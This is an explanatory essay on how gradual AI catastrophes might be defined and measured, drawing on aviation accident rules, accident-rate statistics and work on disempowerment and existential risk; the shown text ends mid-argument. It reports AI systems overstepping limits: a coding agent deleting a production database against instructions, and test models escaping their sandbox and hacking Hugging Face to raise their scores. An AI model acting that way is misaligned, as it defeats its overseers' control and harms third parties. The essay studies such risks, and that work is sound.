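# Measuring AI catastrophes that unfold gradually and have no clear end point

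## What counts as an accident, and which outcomes have no clear end point

Some of the harms researchers fear from artificial intelligence (AI) would arrive suddenly, like an attack or a crash. Others would build up over years, through changes that are each too small to make the news. Measuring a gradual AI catastrophe means finding out whether such a harm is under way and how far it has gone. This is hard because safety statistics mostly rely on counting events. Aviation authorities divide the number of crashes by the number of flights, and hospitals divide deaths in surgery by the number of operations. A slow loss of human influence over the economy, or decay of shared knowledge, may never produce an event to count. People who study such outcomes therefore look to existing methods for tracking slow change, such as those used to date recessions, declare famines and score democratic decline.

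### How aviation defines an accident

Counting works only where people agree on what to count, and aviation has gone a long way towards that agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets the rules in Annex 13 to its founding treaty. SKYbrary's *Accident*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, reproduces the wording. For an aircraft with people aboard, an accident is an occurrence that has to do with its operation, falls between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off, and meets at least one of these conditions:

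- someone dies or suffers a serious injury from being in the aircraft, from direct contact with any part of it (including a part that has come off) or from its jet blast;
- the aircraft suffers damage that harms its strength, performance or handling and would normally call for a major repair or a new component;
- the aircraft is missing, or lies where nobody can reach it.

The definition excludes injuries from natural causes, injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other, and injuries to stowaways hiding outside the normal cabin areas. It also excludes damage confined to an engine, a tyre or an antenna. An injury is fatal if the person dies within thirty days of the accident. According to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), serious injuries include those that put a person in hospital for more than 48 hours,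 starting within seven days, and any broken bone except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose.

If a flight hits turbulence and a passenger breaks an arm, that counts as an accident, but a cracked finger alone does not. A fatal heart attack on board does not count either, because the cause was natural. Two inspectors who disagree about whether the pilot should have flown around the storm will still record the event the same way, because they need only facts that leave a trace, such as a hospital admission, an X-ray or a repair bill. They do not have to settle who was at fault, and ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* gives prevention as the sole aim of the later investigation.

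Some of the limits are arbitrary. The thirty-day rule exists, according to the Annex, "for statistical uniformity only". A passenger who dies on day 31 is recorded as seriously injured rather than killed, but the accident is counted either way.

The rule for missing aircraft is clever because it doesn't require anyone to have seen the crash. An aircraft counts as missing once the official search has ended without finding the wreckage, so an authority's decision to end the search adds one to the total.

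Inspectors agree less about near misses than about results. Annex 13 has a separate category, the serious incident, for cases with a high probability of an accident. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's investigation bureau (BAAI), has an older wording in which accidents and serious incidents differ "only in the result". The probability of an accident can't be confirmed as directly as an injury on an X-ray, so the British investigators list typical cases, such as an aborted take-off from a closed runway, to reduce disputes.

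An endpoint is an outcome defined clearly enough, as accidents are, for observers to agree whether and when it happened. Statisticians can calculate an event rate for an endpoint by dividing the number of events by the exposure, meaning the amount of activity that could have produced them. Three outcomes that worry AI researchers have no endpoint, or only a disputed one. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Epistemic degradation is a decline in people's individual and collective ability to form accurate beliefs and sound judgements. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps, without a takeover.

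### Loss of control

A counterpart to Annex 13 for loss of control would have to specify which system is out of whose control, for how long, and whether the case still counts if people regain control. Two definitions that came out of large consultations differ on the last point. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, requires that systems run outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) applied both definitions to a real case, in which a coding system wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. They concluded that the case meets the Code's definition, because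 the user could not reliably direct the system, but not the Report's, because regaining control was simple.

A bigger case came in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find material that would raise their scores (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Observers called it the first real-world loss of control. It looks doubtful that the case counts as one on the Report's wording, because OpenAI eventually noticed and stepped in, so there was a way to regain control. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, regard such episodes as primarily a security problem.

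Even people who agree that the Hugging Face break-in counts as an accident could disagree about how many accidents it was. A plane crash is one event, but hundreds of agents took part in the break-in, and nobody has settled whether that makes one occurrence or hundreds. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Whether the tally for 2026 is one or tens of thousands depends almost entirely on the unit of counting.

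The closest AI equivalent of aviation's Annex 13 is in legislation. *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists loss of control that causes death or bodily injury among the act's "critical safety incidents". Different people could apply these tests and reach the same answer, but the tests are narrow. Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, and harm spread over many small events doesn't count as a single incident, however large the total.

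Researchers who want precise outcomes face the same trade-off. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but could estimate an economic cost for only 12. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, whose cost they note is unusually easy to calculate. They left out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", but only in its active form, in which a system works against human oversight. They set aside the passive form, in which people hand over decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until nobody understands those decisions well enough to intervene. The passive form can happen without any malfunction, so there may be no incident to report.

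*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) moves furthest from the idea of a clear end point. Its working definition treats control as the ability to set goals and achieve them. People can lose that ability gradually, and to systems far below superintelligence, and this was already possible long ago. The definition therefore provides no first case from which to start a count.

### Epistemic degradation

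Defining an accident to shared knowledge would first require knowing what undamaged knowledge looks like. Inspectors can compare a damaged aircraft wing with its design specification, but a society's beliefs have no such document.

Some papers do describe the damage. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) borrows the term "knowledge collapse" from the researcher Peterson for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds dependence on AI as the intermediary through which people learn about the world, and "monocultures" in which a few ways of framing problems crowd out the rest. All of these are matters of degree, and a small amount may be harmless or even good. Training that makes a chatbot more accurate and less abusive also narrows the range of what it writes, as *Narrowing the Horizon* acknowledges. The definition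 would have to separate narrowing that removes errors from narrowing that removes knowledge, which is much harder than distinguishing between physical injuries.

Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cites a documented 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. This is one of the firmer numbers, but the decline is not obviously an injury. A programmer who gets a correct answer privately from a chatbot loses nothing today, and any loss falls on people who would have read the public answer later. The decline would count as an accident under a 20% threshold but not under a 30% one, and neither threshold corresponds to anything that happened to anyone. Kallel treats the evidence as partial and does not think catastrophe is guaranteed.

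### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the end state as one in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This is hard to use as a definition because people applying it independently could disagree about what "meaningfully" means. A numerical threshold could address this. Workers have received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, so one could define disempowerment as labour's share falling below, say, 20%.

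That number would misclassify cases in both directions. A population might keep its influence at 15% by owning capital and electing governments that tax it, although Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states which no longer depend on their citizens' labour would keep representing them. A population could also lose its influence at 50%, through what the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux calls agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, he describes an AI that casts no vote but shapes which options people see, so that they never learn of the ones it left out. He warns that there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" at which people lose their agency.

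Aviation's thirty-day limit is also arbitrary, but it works because it only classifies deaths that everyone agrees took place. A threshold on labour's share of income would itself determine whether and when a catastrophe happened. Moving the threshold by five points would put the catastrophe in a different decade or mean that it never happened.

Ordinary statistics might not help either. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, output rises and people stay rich, or may even get richer, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. They also describe the loss as "effectively irreversible", a feature that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also emphasizes. So the definition would need to say that people's influence has fallen and will not recover, and no inspector could confirm the second part at the time.

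### Three dates and two kinds of measure

A slow decline has no moment of impact, but three dates can describe its course. Gum disease is an everyday example. The onset date is when observers judge that the decline began, which here is when the gum started to come away from the tooth. This did not hurt, and a dentist can only estimate the date later from old X-rays. The point of no return is the date after which realistic means can no longer reverse the decline, because in this case too much bone has gone for any available treatment to save the tooth. The recognition date is when observers declare that the decline is under way, which here is the appointment at which the dentist finds the disease. If that appointment comes before the point of no return, the patient may keep the tooth.

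In most air crashes, these dates fall so close together that they don't need separate names. A missing aircraft is an exception, because the accident is recognized only when the search ends. With AI the gaps could be long, and the point of no return is the hardest date to fix because it depends on what counts as a realistic chance of recovery. Boudreaux, in the RAND interview, gives several reasons why lost agency might stay lost. AI systems in charge would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Because skills and costs change gradually, the point of no return could be a period of years rather than a single date.

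Losing a tooth to gum disease is an event, but a count of lost teeth would have stayed at zero through all the years when treatment could have worked. This is why dentists also measure the gap between gum and tooth, in millimetres, at check-ups. The gap is a state measure, meaning it describes a condition at one moment and can be read whether or not anything has happened. A state measure doesn't need an endpoint, as an event count over a period does, but it needs a scale, and someone still has to decide which readings are bad.

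Boudreaux suggests several state measures for AI: how often people override its recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad its authority is. These measures need interpretation. People may override the AI less often because they have stopped thinking, or because its advice has improved.

### What the absence of a declaration is worth

As of early December 2026, no government or international body has declared an AI catastrophe of any of these three kinds. For active loss of control, this is some evidence that none has happened. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) counts break-ins and breakouts by AI agents as having already occurred, and full escape as still hypothetical. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the rogue agents of 2026 became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Hugging Face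 noticed the intrusion and went to the police. However, OpenAI did not name its own models as the source of the attack until five days after Hugging Face had made it public. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind AI's capabilities, and Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect or to trace to a cause.

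The lack of a declaration that epistemic degradation or gradual disempowerment has begun is very weak evidence that it hasn't. No institution is responsible for making one, there is no agreed definition to apply, and no victim would notice a specific incident and report it. Either process could have begun years ago, begin decades from now, or never begin, and the public record today would look the same. This reasoning doesn't support the claim that the decline has already started, either. Establishing that claim would require repeated measurements of society's condition, taken the same way each time, and Boudreaux told RAND that there has so far been no way to assess how deploying a new model affects human agency.

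## How a catastrophe could build up without a single event

Risk analysts usually break a danger into steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides it into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model that can help make them, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass illness and death. Gradual loss of control, which Chin lists separately from sudden loss, has no obvious event, unless the whole decline counts as one.

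What researchers should measure depends on the course they expect the decline to take. They need to track current conditions if they expect a steady decline, but if they expect strain to build up until a sudden collapse, they also need to estimate how close that collapse is, which current conditions alone won't show.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do today. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that these institutions can't run without people's work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a modern economy or state that didn't need people.

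For example, farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because they want to earn money, and customers can buy it because they are paid for their own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, so companies largely make what people want to buy. If AI systems did most jobs more cheaply, customers would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make things for them.

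Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. AI could compete for those jobs too. This could happen without any company intending harm, because a company that has people check every decision could lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Students may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire and push them towards AI sooner.

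Culture also depends on people. Harmful ideas have always needed people to believe and spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write and spread ideas could remove this limit. A small early case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 could take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

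Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue as evidence of what happens when this need weakens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less reason to listen to everyone else. The evidence is mixed, since Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still taxes wages, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if wages disappeared.

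### A loop in which every step looks reasonable

One might hope that a healthy institution would make up for a failing one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such repairs can simply move the problem somewhere else. Their example of redistribution, combined with what they write about lobbying, gives this loop:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, and many people lose their wages.
2. Voters ask the government to tax AI companies and share out the money, and the government agrees.
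3. The government now gets most of its revenue from AI companies and little from its citizens' work.
4. Citizens lose leverage over the government, because it no longer depends on their taxes. The government gains leverage over citizens, because it pays their income.
5. AI companies spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising for looser rules. The government depends on those profits, so it has a reason to give way.
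6. Companies replace more workers, and the loop starts again with people in a weaker position.

Nobody in this loop has to make a mistake or break a law, and most people would welcome the payments in step 2. Household incomes would then recover, which would hide the loss of bargaining power. Wages could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise while automation spreads and then collapse before AI can do every job.

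The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4, because citizens who no longer fund a government can still vote it out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue while politicians come to rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and even explain what the law is. People might also try to keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, but the paper cites the researcher Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. These replies show that the loop could happen, but not how likely it is or how many years each cycle would take.

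### Many small harms and one trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compares two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Under her decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI does this abruptly, as in the thought experiment where a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over years, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

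Metal fatigue in an aircraft wing is similar. A crack grows a little on each flight, and every flight lands safely until ordinary turbulence breaks the wing. The crash is an event with a date, even though the damage that caused it built up gradually.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, governments fail to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

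This trigger is so large that it is hard to tell how much the slow damage matters, since a simultaneous blackout on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario would illustrate the hypothesis better if the shock that destroyed society in 2040 were one that people could have survived in 2025.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points out that COVID-19 grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. But the world economy was growing again by 2021, so the pandemic is also evidence of resilience.

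### Whether a catastrophe needs a decisive moment

Ord's *The precipice* (2020) seems to rule out slow accumulation by definition. Ord uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in total. He says an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

A gradual catastrophe is decisive because of its effect on the future. In Ord's account, humanity loses its potential when something locks it into a bad set of futures. These could be futures without people, without civilization, or with a civilization of little or no value that nobody can change. According to the EA Forum's summary, he divides dystopias of this last kind by how many of the people living in them want them. Gradual disempowerment would probably be the kind that nobody wants.

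The point of no return is the natural candidate for a decisive moment in a slow decline, but people might not notice it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a case suggesting that a catastrophe can happen at that point even if most people are unaware of it. A dictatorship takes over the world, and people organize a resistance, hoping to overthrow it within their lifetimes. Only the regime's inner circle knows that its AI technology has made this impossible. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens at the takeover. If people later learned the truth, they would be discovering an old catastrophe rather than suffering a new one. They might also never learn it and rationally go on hoping for the rest of their lives, in which case the point of no return would have no recognition date.

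In this example people at least notice the takeover, even though they misjudge how long it will last. Gradual disempowerment might involve no takeover, only a chance of recovery that gets slightly smaller each year. One of the definitions that Greaves considers can handle this. It compares the expected value of humanity's future at two times, where "expected" means averaged over the real chances of each outcome, whatever people believe those chances to be. An existential catastrophe occurs between time 1 and time 2 if

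$$E_1 - E_2 > \alpha\,(E_1 - E_X)$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the expected values at the two times, $E_X$ is the value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, and $\alpha$ is a large fraction, such as 50% or 90%.

Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 points today and would be 0 after extinction, and that losing 50% of today's value counts as an existential catastrophe ($\alpha$ = 50%). If the expected value falls by 3 points a year, the loss reaches 51 points after 17 years. An existential catastrophe has then occurred, although no single day or year was decisive.

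A sharp point of no return can fit Ord's definition even if nobody notices it. If the chances of a good future fade slowly, people still end up with only bad futures, but there is no single event. Ord may not mean to exclude such cases. The essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* also applies the term "existential catastrophe" to slower cases, and cites his discussion of climate change, where he worries less about humanity ending this century than about how people's actions now could affect later centuries.

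The definition with two times could in principle be used to date a slow catastrophe, but it doesn't help anyone measure one. No instrument can measure the real chances, and Greaves acknowledges that it is unclear which level of theory, from biology to social science, should be used to determine them.

### Resistance and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh are too smooth. He says they include feedback that reinforces the decline but not feedback that could slow or reverse it. He finds it implausible that people would watch their influence disappear without organizing against it.

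Jedlička's evidence is mostly historical. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent resistance to AI includes hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning training data, and strikes in the creative industries. He adds that the workers who lose their jobs to AI are often highly skilled, and may be better placed to organize than workers in earlier waves of automation. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social security, may absorb job losses better than the United States, so he doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

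People might even react to the technology before it arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by people's expectation that AI will transform the world. This expectation could lead people to halt or redirect AI development, much as a rumour can start a run on a solvent bank.

The scenarios include some forces that counteract the build-up of risk, so the charge that they contain only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh draws the build-up as a zigzag, to allow for local recoveries, and argues that society's ability to correct itself weakens as the damage accumulates. She also describes a case in which citizens resist growing government surveillance and governments respond by expanding it further. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution, but expect governments with AI-run security forces to be able to predict unrest and shut it down before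 it has much effect. They also argue that companies and countries that hold back on AI will lose ground to those that don't, so limits on AI would mostly buy time.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023, when studios couldn't make films without them, but a studio that could replace every writer would have little to fear from a strike. The Luddites failed to stop the looms even though factories still needed workers. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, so people have to notice the decline while they still have leverage.

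Jedlička concedes that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning.

### Three curves

Kulveit and colleagues describe a steady decline in people's influence over their institutions, which may never include a sudden drop. Observers would need to know how much influence people still have and how fast it is falling. The paper proposes indicators for this, such as AI's share of economic output. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, gives a 40% chance that humanity will gradually cede control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. On this forecast, extinction would be the only indisputable event, and it might come a decade after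 people lost control.

In Kasirzadeh's account, society declines unevenly, with partial recoveries, and then collapses. How far it has declined is a poor guide to when it will collapse, because the timing also depends on the size of the next shock. Observers would need to know how large a shock society can still absorb. Ecologists have a similar problem with lakes, which can turn suddenly from clear to murky. One warning sign they look for is slower recovery from small disturbances. For society, the equivalent might be markets or power grids taking longer to recover from minor failures. Kasirzadeh leaves open which early warning signs would work.

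If Jedlička is right, people's influence follows many paths, and some of them rise again after a strike, an election or a revolt. A world average could stay level while people lost influence in one country and regained it in another, so each country would need its own graph.

For the first ten or fifteen years, all three accounts could produce the same readings. A fall from 100 to 80 could be part of a steady slide, the approach to a collapse, or a dip that people are about to reverse. Observers who wait to see whether the readings recover avoid a false alarm if the fall is a dip, but in the other two cases they may wait until it is too late to act.

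## What accident rates assume and where they fail

One could estimate the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, as safety engineers do for plane crashes, instead of waiting to see how the measurements change. Event rates work very well for airlines and driverless cars, but they rely on conditions that a slow decline doesn't meet.

### From a count to a rate

According to ICAO, airlines had 85 accidents on 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. People died in four of those accidents, so the fatal accident rate was 0.11 per million departures.

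Chance affects both counts. With exactly the same underlying risk, airlines might have had 78 accidents, or 94. Statisticians usually describe this scatter with the Poisson model, which applies when events are rare, independent of each other and equally likely in every unit of exposure. If the true rate is $\lambda$ accidents per flight, the probability of exactly $k$ accidents in $n$ flights is

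$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda n)^k\, e^{-\lambda n}}{k!}$$

The expected number of accidents is $\lambda n$, and actual counts typically differ from it by about its square root, or roughly 9 for a count of 85. A 95% confidence interval contains the true rates under which the observed count would not be surprising. For all accidents in 2025, the interval is about 1.8 to 2.8 per million departures, and for fatal accidents it is about 0.03 to 0.27.

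The interval for fatal accidents is wide because it is based on only four accidents. ICAO reports that the fatal rate fell by 60% from 2024, when there were ten fatal accidents, and presents this as a significant achievement. But if the risk had been the same in both years, a split at least as uneven as ten and four would have occurred about 18% of the time.

The model also fits accidents better than deaths. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 in the same year, because a single accident killed 260 people. Passengers on the same plane tend to die together, so their deaths are not independent.

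Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, measures exposure in miles. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same places have 3.77, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower. Its cars had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 at the human rate. The uncertainty interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.58 to 0.78, so chance can't explain the difference.

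Waymo has to adjust the human crash rate before comparing it with its own. US police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo also weights the human figures by where its own cars drive, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Both rates must also use the same unit. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and nationally there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing driverless vehicles' crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make them look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

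### What a record of zero can show

If no accidents have occurred, dividing accidents by exposure gives a rate of zero, which is a poor estimate. Ten operations without a death don't show that the operation is perfectly safe, but they are evidence against a very high death rate, because at such a rate a patient would probably have died by now.

The Poisson formula shows how high the rate could still be. With $k = 0$, the probability of passing $n$ units of exposure without an event is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

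$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because $\ln 20$ is 2.996. This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons reporting keyhole operations without a death. A hundred such operations are still compatible with a death rate of 3%. The exact figures in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, are 29 trials without a failure to bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 to bound it below 1% and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

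The trials have to be independent, and they should resemble real use. AI developers' safety reports often give rates of 0% from trials that don't meet these conditions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result based on repeated attempts at one task. Thirty attempts at one task provide little evidence about other tasks, and readers can't calculate an upper bound on the true rate from a reported 0% unless they know the number of trials.

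Aviation can meet the standard because it has so much exposure. Showing that a type of accident happens less than once in ten million flights takes 30 million flights without one, and the world's airlines fly that many in under ten months. Cars need longer, and Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that developers would have to test-drive autonomous vehicles for hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that they are reliable. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* puts the distance at 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the rate. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo has driven just under 275 million miles, which is too few for the company to test deaths separately yet.

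Suppose everyone agrees that no AI catastrophe has happened in the four years since ChatGPT came out. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes per year, which means a 53% chance of at least one in any given year. Four years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out an annual risk of about one in two.

With such a short record, the bound also depends on technical choices. The rule of three uses only the count. Bayesian statisticians instead start from a prior, a description of what they believed about the rate before seeing the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that priors meant to add no information give very different answers when nothing has happened. For ten event-free trials, the upper bound ranges from almost zero to about 24%. After four event-free years, the upper bound on the yearly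 chance is 45% with one common prior and 36% with another.

Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on existing knowledge. In their example, none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on scans. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But doctors knew that the old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on this lowers the bound to 0.11%. There has been no earlier transition to AI on which to base a similar prior.

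They also warn against using the bound as an estimate. A newborn girl was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if doctors used the rule of three for the false positive rate, but 5.3% if they used the best estimate. The cautious choice made her positive result look less credible than it was, and using 0.75 as the yearly rate of AI catastrophe could cause the same error.

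### Five assumptions

Accident rate calculations assume that observers agree on what counts as an event, that they notice events promptly, that exposure consists of many similar units, that the underlying risk is stable, and that one event doesn't change the chance of the next. Airline accidents meet all five assumptions reasonably well, but the three slow outcomes don't.

| Assumption | Airline accidents | Loss of control | Epistemic degradation | Gradual disempowerment |
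|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Prompt observation | Usually within hours | Sometimes, if the system acts against people; rarely, if people hand over control | No | No |
| Many similar units | 38 million flights a year | Many runs of AI agents, but of very different kinds | Many people, but they share a few AI systems | About 200 countries, closely linked |
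| Stable risk | Roughly | No, as models keep changing | No | No |
| No lasting effect on the next event | Mostly | Only if people regain control | Unlikely | No |

Aviation's definitions are imperfect too. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 2025 on 38.7 million flights, while ICAO counted 85 on 38 million. The flight totals are nearly the same, so most of the gap must come from what each organisation includes. Either series can still show whether flying is getting safer, as long as its rules stay the same.

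Slow outcomes lack even one rule for counting cases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) give a template for questions about AI harm, roughly "among these people or systems, exposed in this way, how many suffered this harm per year?" For gradual disempowerment, the people and the exposure are easy to name, but the template also requires a harm that can be counted.

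Late observation raises the upper bound from $3/n$ to $3/(dn)$, where $d$ is the fraction of events that observers would have noticed by now. If $d$ is 20%, four years with no observed events bound the rate at 3.75 per year, which excludes almost nothing. If $d$ is zero, there is no bound, and $d$ may be close to zero for epistemic degradation and gradual disempowerment.

Changes in the risk have a similar effect. Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. This seems tolerable for a car that does much the same job each year. But Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and the models improved as well. Years without a catastrophe when AI was weaker and less widely used are therefore little evidence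 about later years. If the yearly rate of catastrophe doubles every year, four years without one give an upper bound on the rate of 1.6 for the latest year and 3.2 for the coming one, which corresponds to a chance of catastrophe as high as 96% in the coming year.

One event can also make later ones more or less likely. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended all its autonomous driving and the rest of the industry slowed down, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That crash made others less likely for a while. In the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each loss of bargaining power makes the next one more likely.

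### Why humanity as a single unit has no rate

When a plane crashes, other planes keep flying, so a crash rate describes something that can happen again. Humanity can irreversibly lose its influence only once, so the record will always contain either zero such events or one.

Counting years instead of worlds gives more data points, but four years of one world are not four independent trials. They are more like four hours of one flight. Four hours without trouble don't prove that a plane will be safe for a fifth, because it may be running out of fuel.

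In mathematical terms, the risk at each moment $t$ is a hazard $h(t)$, and the probability of getting through $T$ years without an event is

$$e^{-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt}$$

A record with no accidents limits only the total hazard so far, to about 3, and does not limit the hazard in any later year. A risk that stays near zero for four years and then rises sharply fits that record just as well as a risk that was always tiny. With many planes, engineers would see how the hazard changes with age, because some planes would fail early and others late.

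People can still give probabilities for a single unit, such as Critch's 40% forecast of a gradual loss of control. Such forecasts are judgements about arguments, and nobody can check them against a count of events. If people keep control, that outcome will be compatible with both a 40% forecast and a 1% forecast. Human extinction would also leave nobody to record it, so every record that people can read shows zero cases, whatever the risk was.

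### Counting incidents inside a slow process

One way round this is to count smaller harms that occur along the way, such as a court ruling that cites an invented case or a chatbot conversation that makes a crisis worse. There are many of these, and they have dates and victims. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit mostly news reports, held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news automatically, held 9,218.

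Neither total is a rate. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things:

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per unit of exposure} \times \text{share reported}$$

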